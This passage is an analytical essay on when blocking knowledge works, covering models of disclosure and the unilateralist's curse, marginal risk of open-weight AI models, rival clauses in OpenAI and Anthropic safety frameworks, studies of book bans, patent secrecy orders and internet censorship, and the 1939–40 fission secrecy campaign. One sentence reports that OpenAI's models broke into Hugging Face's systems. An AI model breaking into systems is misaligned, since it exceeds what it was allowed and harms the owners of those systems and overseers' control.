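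Let *a* be what the story is worth to an outlet that is the only one to publish it. If all *n* outlets published, they would share the readers and each would earn *a*/*n*. One might expect the government to pay each of them this much, or *a* in total. But once the others have agreed to keep quiet, an outlet that breaks ranks has the story to itself and earns the full *a*. The government must therefore pay *a* to every outlet. Payments are also inefficient, because bribes are illegal or have to take clumsy forms such as favourable regulation, so it costs the government τ to give an outlet one unit of benefit. If staying in office is worth *r* to the government, it silences the media only if

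*r* ≥ *n*τ*a*.

Suppose an exclusive story is worth 10, τ is 1, and staying in office is worth 45. The government can afford to silence four outlets, which costs 40, but not five, which would cost 50. The fifth outlet protects the public even if it adds no new readers or evidence.

The same reasoning applies to companies that withhold a technology. The more of them hold back, the more customers the first to release it can expect to attract, so restraint by some companies may raise a rival's rate of open release. For example, if closing the leak route and persuading one competitor to wait raised the remaining release rate from 0.9 to 1.2, the total would return to 2.0 and the gain would be lost. Besley and Prat's model is more extreme than most real cases because it assumes that one report informs everyone and that every outlet has the same evidence. An open-weight release comes close to meeting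 the first assumption, but the second fails when a rival has reached only part of the capability.

### When any one holder can release

Holders with no hope of profit may also release knowledge because they think it will do good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of scientists who have accidentally created a dangerous virus. Most think publishing the discovery is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

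The curse is that the most optimistic member of a group makes the decision for everyone. Suppose that 20 people hold some knowledge whose release would do more harm than good. They are careful, and each has only a 5% chance of mistakenly concluding that release would be beneficial. If they judge independently and act on their own conclusions, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

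With 50 holders, it is 92%. None of them needs to be reckless or malicious.

A holder who knows about the curse can demand stronger evidence before acting. Suppose each person's estimate of the benefit equals the true value plus a random error that follows a bell curve. If each person has a 5% chance of wrongly favouring release, the true value lies 1.64 standard deviations below zero. To reduce the whole group's risk to 5%, each of the 20 people must have only a 0.26% chance of acting wrongly, which they can achieve by releasing the knowledge only when their own estimate is more than about 1.15 standard deviations above zero. This extra caution would rarely prevent a release that was equally beneficial. If the true value were 1.64 standard deviations above zero, each person would still have a 69% chance of favouring release, and at least one of the 20 almost certainly would.

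Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg also suggest that holders pool their evidence, defer to a majority, or ask themselves why nobody else has acted. They call the general idea a principle of conformity. But the majority may be wrong, and a field in which everyone waits for everyone else could suppress much useful work. Bostrom and his colleagues also note that the unilateralist's curse is reversed when any one member can veto a project, because then the most pessimistic member decides.

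The 64% figure assumes that the holders' errors are independent. If all 20 read the same reports and make the same mistakes, the chance of a release falls towards 5%. It rises if some of them gain personally from a release, as a company might. The risk also depends on what each person holds. Anthropic let more than 50 organisations use Mythos Preview in April 2026 but kept the weights, so none of them could release the model, and the number of people who could stayed small. Any of the organisations could still disclose a software flaw that the model had found.

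### Would attackers have acquired it anyway?

Publication changes the balance between attackers and defenders only through knowledge that one side would otherwise have lacked, so it matters which side would have waited longer for it. The arrival-rate model seems to support a researcher who says that attackers will soon have the knowledge whatever she does, but Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders would soon have it too.

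If attackers would otherwise acquire some knowledge at a rate of 2.0 a year and defenders at 0.5, publication brings it to attackers six months earlier on average and to defenders two years earlier. This difference could easily justify publishing, particularly if attackers already share such information privately. With the rates reversed, publication would mostly help attackers. In either case, the researcher might do better to tell only the defenders, if she can identify them and trust them to keep it secret.

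Earlier warning helps defenders only if they can act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore also consider whether an effective remedy exists and how hard it is to spread. Computer security researchers have good reasons to disclose many flaws, because software is often easy to patch. But an AI technique for making convincing fake recordings exploits how people judge what they see and hear, which no company can patch. For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against simply adopting the disclosure customs of computer security.

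A worked example can help attackers even if the basic idea is already public, because they may know the idea without being able to use it. The relevant rate is therefore the rate at which attackers would acquire something they can use, which may be much lower than the rate at which the idea appears in print.

### Marginal risk

The debate about open-weight models depends on a similar comparison. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that critics often describe what a criminal could do with an open model but don't ask what the same criminal could do without one. They propose measuring marginal risk, which is the risk that open models add beyond that of closed models and older tools such as web search.

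In Kapoor and colleagues' method, the investigator starts with a specific threat and assesses how large the risk already is and how well existing defences work. The investigator then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. For example, an open model can write fraudulent emails aimed at a particular victim, but email services and operating systems have defences that work regardless of who wrote the email. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to published studies of several kinds of misuse and found that most had left out some of these steps. They concluded that the research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk in many cases, not that open models are safe. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing open models in this way before releasing it.

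We need the comparison to know what a block achieves, but it is hard to make because nobody has a complete record of who is using the existing models. Casper and colleagues point out that the use of open-weight models is too scattered for researchers to fully understand where they have spread and what effects they have had.

The main objection is that many releases that each add little risk can add a great deal together. Suppose that the yearly chance of some disaster is 1%, and that every release multiplies it by 1.1. The first release raises it to 1.1%, an increase of 0.1 percentage points, which its developer may reasonably call small. The next developer starts from 1.1% and adds a tenth of that. After 20 releases, the chance is about 6.7%.

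One remedy is to measure every release against the same fixed starting point. If developers agreed that the chance must never exceed 1.5%, they could make four releases, which would bring the chance to 1.46%, but not a fifth. OpenAI and Anthropic already use fixed dates to define some of their danger thresholds, so a model can reach one even if a rival recently released an equally dangerous model. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the first biological threshold if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic defines one of its thresholds by comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

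However, a developer cannot use a fixed starting point to work out what its own restraint would achieve. Suppose the yearly risk is 1% if neither of two companies releases a model and 5% if one or both do. Each company, expecting the other to go ahead, can correctly calculate that its own release adds nothing, yet together they add four percentage points. Neither can lower the risk alone, so they need an agreement, or a government that restricts both.

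Kapoor and colleagues partly avoid the objection because they evaluate open models as a class. It applies fully when a single developer uses the idea to justify a single release. If no rival has released an equivalent model, the first developer to release one brings the knowledge forward by 1/Λ, or six months with the invented rates. Once a rival has irreversibly released one, the same decision may not bring the knowledge forward at all. A developer who treats a rival's likely release as if it had already happened gives up this delay.

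### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explicitly allows the company to lower its own safeguard requirements in an area if another developer creates or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability in that area without comparable safeguards. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

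OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and must judge that the change will not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the policy, mentions only a rival that releases a dangerous system, but the policy also covers a rival that develops one without releasing it. This matters because a model that stays inside a company adds less to what outsiders can already do.

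A rival's release can also influence OpenAI's decisions less conspicuously, because OpenAI's internal safety advisers ordinarily consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when they judge whether a new model's safeguards are adequate. The special conditions in the policy's rival clause do not apply to this judgment.

OpenAI may change these rules. In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, the company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the rewrite was under way. On 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company still used the existing framework to classify its Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity.

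Anthropic introduced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2023 as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The version effective from July 2026 takes rivals into account by separating what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit unilaterally to the industry-wide recommendations because, if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

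Anthropic still accepts a strict duty to delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay lasts until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This fits the arrival-rate model, since a delay lasts longest when other sources are slow.

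Without such a lead, Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models reduce its own contribution to the risk. If it does so when the industry-wide risk is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is small.

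Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) agree to proceed with a model only if they judge that model's own systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to society, to be acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the code and with Californian law, contains a similar rule. If the risk remaining after safeguards is above acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless added safeguards reduce it enough. The rule makes no exception for a rival's release, so OpenAI would have to meet it even after using the rival clause in its other policy, although the company itself decides what is acceptable.

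### The case for and against such clauses

When knowledge is about to arrive from other sources, one developer's restraint delays it little and may lose the developer customers, revenue and influence. A promise to hold back whatever happens is then hard to keep, and the company may break it when it matters most. GovAI, a research centre, makes this point in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of Anthropic's new policy, adds that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones, so on this view the change was partly an effort to be more candid.

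Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to OpenAI's clause as soon as it appeared. Much of the problem is that OpenAI must avoid a "meaningful" increase in overall risk, but a series of adjustments could each fall below that standard and together exceed it. OpenAI also decides for itself whether an increase is meaningful, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. GovAI worries that other developers will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that Anthropic's new reports still rely largely on the company's own account of itself.

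OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its rival limits the damage. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 90 and a careless rival at 40. OpenAI could drop to 41 if that met its other conditions, but no lower unless the rival dropped further. If every developer followed the same clause, they could not keep lowering their safeguards indefinitely in response to each other. But the least careful developer would set the minimum for all of them, and that developer may have made no promises.

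Anthropic's condition has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't cover a lead shared by two companies. If two companies are one month apart and the next is nine months behind them, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to delay on that ground, even though together they could hold back a dangerous capability for most of a year. Anthropic has also made commitments for cases where it can be confident that other developers are following the same safety recommendations. These would help if the two companies could verify each other's conduct, but without that confidence, each may go ahead because it expects the other to.

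A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards in response to a rival's release is easier to defend when that release is irreversible. Once an open-weight model is in circulation, refusing the same help through a closed service mainly inconveniences people who cannot run the open model. If the rival has released only a closed model, the rival or its government may still withdraw it, but withdrawal achieves less if other companies have already relaxed their safeguards. OpenAI's clause treats both kinds of release alike.

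All of these policies allow a company to do more than its rivals. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, the company later postponed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision precautionary and said the company would use the time to improve its protection of model weights and its standards for making models behave as intended. With the invented rates, the chance that a rival source delivers a given capability is about 21% during any six weeks and 86% during a year, so a developer is much less likely to lose its lead through a short pause like this one than through a year-long one.

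## Statistical studies of book bans, secrecy orders and internet censorship

To measure a block's effect, researchers have to estimate what people would have printed, invented or read without it. They cannot observe this directly, so they compare what was blocked with something similar that was not.

### Printers and the lists of forbidden books

The University of Paris issued the first formal list of forbidden books in 1544, fifteen years before the Pope did. Other universities, cities and inquisitions soon issued their own. In *Freedom of the Press?*, Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021) used these lists to test whether printers obeyed. They matched 2,118 banned authors to a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed in Europe up to 1650, and found that banned authors had written 13.5% of the editions. They then recorded whether each city's printers had printed each author in each decade.

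It would be misleading simply to compare a banned author's record before and after the ban, because most books sell less as they age. Comparing banned authors with everyone else would mislead too, because the censors did not choose their targets at random. The difference-in-differences design combines the two comparisons:

effect = (banned after − banned before) − (others after − others before).

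In an invented example, the chance of a city printing a banned author in a given decade falls from 2.3% to 1.0%, while the chance for other authors rises from 1.0% to 1.2%. The estimated effect is −1.3 − 0.2 = −1.5 percentage points. The actual regressions also allow for fixed differences between authors, between cities and between decades, and for how much each city printed in total.

The method assumes that printing of the two groups would have changed in the same way without the ban. Their printing did change in the same way in the decades before most of the lists were issued. The exception was the Roman Index of 1559, whose targets had been doing slightly better than other authors.

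The table gives estimates for seven lists. The estimates for each list cover cities within 500 km of where it was issued, over the three decades before and after. The first column of figures gives the chance that a city printed a soon-to-be-banned author in a given decade, and the other columns give the change in that chance, in percentage points.

| List | Chance before | All cities | Inside the issuing state | Outside it |
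|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1544 | 2.3% | −1.5 | −2.1 | −1.3 |
| Louvain, 1546 | 2.6% | −1.3 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| Venice, 1549 | 1.9% | −1.4 | −3.0 | −1.2 |
| Rome, 1559 | 0.5% | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Antwerp, 1569 | 1.7% | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Parma, 1580 | 1.1% | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Munich, 1582 | 1.3% | −0.3 | −1.2 | −0.2 |

After the Paris list, the chance fell by about two thirds. The number of works printed seems to have fallen even further, but that estimate is imprecise and only weakly significant. The overall changes for Antwerp and Munich are too small to distinguish from zero over three decades, and the change for Rome is weakly significant. In Spain, where the Inquisition had been prosecuting heretics since 1478, the chance was only 0.2% before the first list, so there was hardly anything left to suppress.

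Most of the lists had a larger effect at home than abroad. The effect also tended to be larger in nearby cities. The Paris list, for example, reduced the chance by 2.3 percentage points in cities within 250 km and by 1.3 points further away. Becker and colleagues suggest that nearby printers were better informed about the list or had more to fear from the authorities, though they note that the gap between near and far is generally not statistically significant. Different starting levels could also explain the pattern. Inside Venetian territory the fall was larger than the average starting chance for the whole sample, so printers there had almost certainly published more of the banned authors to begin with. If every city had cut its printing of these authors by the same proportion, the cities that printed them most would still show the largest fall in percentage points.

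The fall outside France is harder to explain, since the Paris theologians had no authority there. Another list may have caused part of it. Louvain, which is well within 500 km of Paris, issued its own list two years later, and that list soon covered some of the cities that the study counts as outside the reach of the Paris ban.

### Where the printing went

According to the historian George Putnam, who relies on anecdotal evidence, the Paris lists drove the book trade to Lyon, Montpellier and other provincial towns where the theologians could not enforce them, and increased printing in Holland. Lyon is close enough to Paris to be in the sample, so if a Lyon printer took on an author whom Paris had dropped, the two changes would roughly cancel out in the estimate. But the measure covers only whether a city printed an author at all, so it would not include extra printing in Lyon of an author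 already printed there. Montpellier is too far from Paris to be included. The fall of two thirds is therefore in the number of places that printed banned authors, and total supply may have fallen by less.

Figures for the Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of German-speaking Europe, fit this pattern. In its Catholic cities, the share of editions by authors whom the Church had banned or would later ban peaked around 1550 and then dropped sharply. In its Protestant cities, the share was about 60% around 1517, stayed fairly steady until 1550, and then declined more slowly. The printing of Luther's works also shifted towards north-eastern Europe, though some had earlier been printed even in northern Italy.

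At first, the lists worked about equally well against Protestants and other authors. From 1559 onwards, they had no measurable effect on banned Protestants compared with Protestants who were not listed. In Italy, this was partly because printers had already nearly stopped publishing such authors. Printers around Antwerp and Munich were still publishing them, so the bans could have reduced publication there but apparently did not. The comparison would miss a general crackdown that affected all Protestant authors equally, but it does suggest that once a movement had its own cities and presses, adding a name to a Catholic list made little difference.

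None of this measures what people read. A catalogue of editions does not show how many old copies people kept, how many they smuggled, or how often a printer put a false city on the title page. The study also treats every work by a listed author as banned, although this was formally true of only about 65% of them.

The censors may also have lost some of the people who produced ideas. Becker and colleagues traced 3,670 notable people from German-speaking countries by their places of birth and death. Among 129 larger cities of the Empire, 100 more forbidden books printed in a decade were associated with about 0.19 more notable immigrants, compared with an average of 0.34. *The unintended consequences of censorship*, a summary that Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2022) wrote for general readers, attributes this to creative people moving to places that resisted censorship. The reverse is also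 possible, since a city that attracts controversial writers will probably print more controversial books. The relationship did not appear in Protestant cities considered separately.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

A secrecy order blocks knowledge in a different way from the Church's book bans. Printers knew which authors the Church had banned, but an engineer whose rival's invention is secret may not know that there is anything to look for.

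In July 1940 the US Congress authorised the Patent Office to order inventors to keep their inventions secret for as long as disclosure might harm national defence. A year later Congress added penalties of up to two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 applications, on subjects from radar and cryptography to synthetic rubber. It cancelled nearly all of them on 30 November 1945. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden end to study the orders' effects, leaving out the atomic bomb patents, which mostly stayed secret.

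To find out whether the inventions had spread despite the orders, he collected 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the title of a patent filed between 1940 and 1945. Nearly 100 of them came from secret patents. If the ideas had spread, their vocabulary should have turned up in other patents and in books. Up to 1945, the words from secret patents became no more common relative to the other new words, either in the text of non-secret patents or in the books Google has scanned. Their use jumped from 1945 and stayed higher through at least 1955.

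Words from patents that officials had reviewed and left public show no similar jump in the scanned books, which makes it less likely that the end of the war alone caused the jump by freeing scientists to publish. The military also classified much of its own research, so the finding is that secrecy orders and the rest of wartime security together kept the ideas out of print.

Keeping inventions out of books is a weaker result than keeping them from the enemy. A spy who copied a radar design would not have published a book about it, and a German engineer who invented the same device would have described it in German, under his own government's secrecy rules. The programme's officials took such sources into account, since they could lift an order if the enemy turned out to have comparable technology. The records of one agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, list only 311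 of 4,837 orders as lifted. This does not show how often the enemy had the technology, because three other agencies had to agree before an order was lifted, and one official wrote that the natural tendency was to play it safe.

### What the wartime orders cost

Gross measured lost follow-on invention by counting how often later patents cited the secret ones. He compared patents that had been secret for years with patents that had been secret for months, because officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy, which would have skewed a simple comparison with public patents. He measured each group against public patents of the same year and technical class. Among applicants without a war research contract, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely ever to be cited than those filed in 1940, and received about 1.65 times as many citations.

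The gap came mainly from patents filed three or four years later, and then it faded. This suggests that inventors eventually found the old patents, but that one generation of improvements never appeared. The counts exclude follow-on work from before February 1947, when the Patent Office began printing citations.

Secrecy orders had no detectable effect on citations to war contractors' patents. Contractors could get permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers, so the orders did not fully block them from sharing it.

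Firms also left the fields where they had received secrecy orders. Among firms without war contracts, a firm that had all its applications in a field declared secret was about 40 percentage points less likely to patent anything in that field by the late 1940s than a firm that had hardly any declared secret. In the late 1950s the difference was still about 25 points. The effect was larger for small firms. Some of these firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross doubts that this is the main explanation, because large firms would then have reacted more strongly than small ones.

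Products also vanished from sale. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared there in 1944 and 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

Gross does not estimate how many of the secret inventions other people reinvented, and he says he cannot rule out that other firms sold products that did the same job as the missing ones. The Patent Office did consider secret applications when settling rival claims to the same invention. Counting the rival-claim cases that involved a secret application would come close to measuring rediscovery, although it would leave out anyone who never applied for an American patent.

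### Secrecy orders since 1951

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made the government's power to impose secrecy orders on patent applications permanent. Orders now last one year, and the government can renew them indefinitely. New orders have become rare, at about one in 5,000 applications between 2005 and 2015, but they accumulate. According to the Federation of American Scientists, 6,471 were in effect at the end of the 2024 fiscal year.

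De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied peacetime secrecy orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. They wanted to compare secrecy with ordinary publication, whereas Gross had compared long secrecy with short. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so its citation count cannot measure its influence during that time. The researchers therefore examined the older, public patents on which each secret invention had built.

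Suppose an antenna patent from 1980 led to an improvement in 1985 that the government made secret, while another antenna patent from 1980 led to an improvement that its inventor published. Inventors can still build on both older patents, but those building on the first can't see the improvement to it. If they produce less than those building on the second, the secrecy order is a plausible reason.

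The researchers matched 1,313 older patents whose successors had become secret with 3,176 whose successors had not. Matched patents had the same technical class, year, and number of citations up to the date of the order. While an order was in force, the affected lines of work produced 40% fewer follow-on patents. The shortfall continued after the government lifted the order. Orders lasted four years on average, and most often only one, so even a short block seems to have had a long effect.

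Firms outside the defence industry showed a similar decline, which is evidence against the idea that military contractors had merely stopped patenting. But the estimate depends on how good the matches are. Officials knew what each invention did, and they may have chosen lines of work that differed from the matched ones in ways that past citations do not reveal. Some of the missing follow-on inventions may also have been secret. And the sample contains only orders that the government eventually lifted, so it provides no evidence about the inventions that officials considered most dangerous.

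The study supports the mechanism that Blasutto and de la Croix assumed for Italian science, in which removing some work leaves later researchers with less to build on. The remaining 60% is not a rate of rediscovery, because an old antenna patent can lead to many improvements unrelated to the secret one. If secrecy slowed a rival's rediscovery by the same 40%, which is a large assumption, the expected delay with the invented arrival rates would rise from six months to about seven.

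A government trying to hold back an enemy aims partly to reduce follow-on work abroad. But the losses in both studies are in American patents, and in the wartime case they fell largely on American firms that the secrecy orders were supposed to protect.

### Fear, friction and flooding

Reading a blocked website leaves no patent or printed edition, so research on internet censorship relies more on surveys, search records and experiments. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021) review much of this research in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*. Following the political scientist Roberts, they distinguish three ways censorship affects a user. Fear is the threat of punishment for reading or spreading something. Friction makes information slower or more expensive to reach, for instance by blocking a website or manipulating search results. Flooding buries information under large amounts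 of other material.

Censorship through fear can deter people, but it draws attention. After Saudi Arabia imprisoned well-known online critics, those it released were less likely to keep criticising the government. Meanwhile, Google searches for their names had increased and their followers had become more hostile to the government. Friction, such as slowing a page down or keeping it out of search results, is less noticeable. People may not realise that a censor is responsible and will often just read something else.

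Internet censorship can backfire if it is sudden. When China blocked Instagram during the Hong Kong protests of 2014, users who wanted to keep sharing photographs turned to virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a connection through another country and so also gave them access to other blocked sites. Hobbs and Roberts describe a "gateway effect", finding that these users then came across politically sensitive material on platforms that China had blocked earlier.

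Much of this depends on Instagram having been popular. People who lose something they use every day have a reason to learn a way around the block that people who never had it lack. The case is therefore better evidence about withdrawing access than about never granting it. It is also evidence against overly broad blocks. If an AI developer's filters block a common and harmless request, some users will switch to an open-weight model, and they will then have a model without those filters for every other purpose.

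Chen and Yang ran a field experiment that gave some students in Beijing uncensored internet access and compared them with students under the usual censorship, to see how censorship affected their economic beliefs and political attitudes. Because the researchers decided who got access, a difference between the groups cannot be explained only by curious or dissatisfied people being more likely to get around a firewall. But because the researchers also supplied the access, the experiment cannot show how many students would have got past the blocking by themselves. Becker and colleagues see this limit in modern research generally, which is why they consider the old lists of forbidden books so useful.

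### Casual and determined seekers

These studies show that incomplete blocks can change what large numbers of people do. They do not show that such blocks would work for dangerous knowledge, because friction deters people who are barely interested. If a page takes an extra hour to reach, most readers will give up, but the delay will hardly matter to someone who has spent months planning an attack.

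A block can therefore have a large average effect and still give almost no protection. Suppose 10,000 people might look up a blocked method, of whom ten mean harm and the rest are just curious. The block deters 95% of the curious and one of the ten who mean harm. Access falls by about 95%, but the number of dangerous people who obtain the method falls only from ten to nine.

Determined people may still lack ability, though. Suppose that eight of the ten lack the skill to find the method elsewhere or work it out themselves, and that the block stops six of them. Now four dangerous people obtain it instead of nine. Total access has still fallen by about 95%, so the two cases would look the same in a study that reported only the total. Judging a block on dangerous knowledge would require knowing how it affects people who are strongly motivated but not very skilled.

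Most of the people in the historical studies were not determined to get around a block. A sixteenth-century printer had a shop and stock to lose and could make a living from other books. The printers who cared most about the banned ideas, or sold to readers who did, could work in Protestant cities where the ban had little effect. The engineers who failed to build on secret patents were very skilled, but they were not trying to get around a block, and most did not know one existed. Their case suggests that secrecy may also work against determined people, because motivation does not help someone who does not know what to look for. Secrecy is much less likely to work against them if the holder has announced what it is withholding.

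Even unskilled people may soon get around a block, given the deskilling that Hagendorff describes. Few of the Instagram users in 2014 could have built a VPN, but they didn't need to, because other people had already written VPN software that was easy to install.

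## Case histories of secret science: fission, cryptography and bird flu

Historians can trace how a few famous secrets got out, which averages over thousands of books and patents do not show. From surviving letters, telegrams and internal reports, they can say almost to the day who knew what. In 1939 a few physicists tried to keep the science of nuclear fission from Hitler. In the 1970s British and American agencies kept new mathematics of secret codes from everyone else. In 2011 advisers to the American government asked two journals to remove the details from papers on bird flu.

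### Szilard's campaign for silence

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, began thinking in 1933 about nuclear chain reactions, in which each reaction releases particles that set off more reactions. No one knew of a process that could sustain one until five years later. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), Szilard persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

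Leo Szilard heard about fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, in New York in January 1939. When he pleaded for secrecy, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris. The urgent question was whether a splitting nucleus gives off neutrons, particles that could split further nuclei. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he wanted physicists in England, France and America to discuss the matter privately, and to publish nothing if the answer was yes. He told Joliot to expect a cable if the Americans agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission work but not secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea.

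By mid-March both groups had found the neutrons. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later, Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to hold them. Then they learned that the French had just published the same finding in *Nature*. Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, which would decide whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought that Joliot would eventually have to stop publishing too, because the others would see his results while he could not see theirs.

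On 31 March one of Szilard's friends cabled the French with a plan. Laboratories would send papers to journals as usual, to prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile the authors would circulate manuscripts among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a rival group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review*. Niels Bohr also went along, though he doubted that anyone could hide important results from military experts.

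Joliot cabled back around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's results. Szilard explained that those results concerned a harmless side effect. Joliot replied that he would publish.

The US government's official history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), attributes the French refusal to one American letter that appeared before everyone had joined the agreement. Weart found more reasons in the French team's recollections. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and he expected somebody to break a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. He needed to be first in order to raise money for nuclear power, and his team doubted that manuscripts passing between four countries would stay out of Germany.

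This is close to the unilateralist's curse that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described, in which one holder of the knowledge who favours release decides for everyone. But Joliot was not reckless, because he thought, as Fermi and Bohr did, that an atomic bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all.

The second French paper, which estimated the number of neutrons, appeared on 22 April. It convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and in Germany two separate letters alerted the government. In Britain, George Thomson warned his government and began experiments. Publication therefore helped both sides. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, says in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) that the real push for the American bomb came from a British committee, which concluded in 1941 that the United States could build one. If Joliot had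 kept quiet, the German programme might have started later, but so might the Allied one.

### The American ban of 1940

When war began in September 1939, British, French and German scientists stopped publishing on fission, but the Americans carried on. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on nuclear reactors, and in April he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold a thesis that was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had meanwhile measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, and their result indicated that a reactor could use this common material. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but he complied when a senior colleague, George Pegram, made the same request.

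In May, Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element usable for fission. About two weeks later, physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process Turner had described. They had not noticed its connection with fission, so they saw no reason to withhold it.

British scientists protested, and this helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who was already writing to journal editors to propose that they send him doubtful papers. A committee of physicists would then decide whether to print them or show them only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so that the authors would get credit. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American journals printed about fission, although it had no legal power. Smyth reports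 that the scheme was "very successful in preventing publication" and congratulates the scientists on their complete cooperation.

The secrecy's most important effect may have been on Germany. Later in 1940, German scientists measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned instead to a rare form of hydrogen but never obtained enough of it. Weart writes that if Fermi's figure had appeared in print, "the course of World War II might conceivably have been changed."

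The qualifier "might conceivably" is needed. The Germans made the mistake on their own. The ban only kept a correction from them, and they would have had to trust that correction over their own measurement. Even with a working reactor, they would still have been far from a bomb. The American project cost $2 billion, five times what Vannevar Bush, who led American wartime research, had estimated in 1942. The ban may well have kept Germany from building a reactor, but there is much less reason to believe that it prevented a German bomb.

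The silence affected scientists in friendly countries too. The French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 also favoured the rare form of hydrogen, and the British followed them in considering carbon an unlikely choice.

### Flyorov, Fuchs and the historians

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported a discovery about uranium in the *Physical Review*. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, describes the paper as of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists, but Flyorov looked for responses and found none. Early in 1942, by then an air force lieutenant, he searched the foreign journals in a university library and noticed that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

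Breit's ban had hidden the results, but the gap in publications revealed that there was something to hide. A steady supply of harmless papers by the same scientists might have concealed the gap, but most of those scientists had moved into secret war work.

The effect of Flyorov's letter is uncertain, because Soviet spies in Britain had been sending reports about the bomb since the autumn of 1941. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, later passed on detailed information, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design. The Soviet Union tested it on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. The historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence. If he is right, stopping every spy would have delayed the Soviet bomb by roughly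 two or three years.

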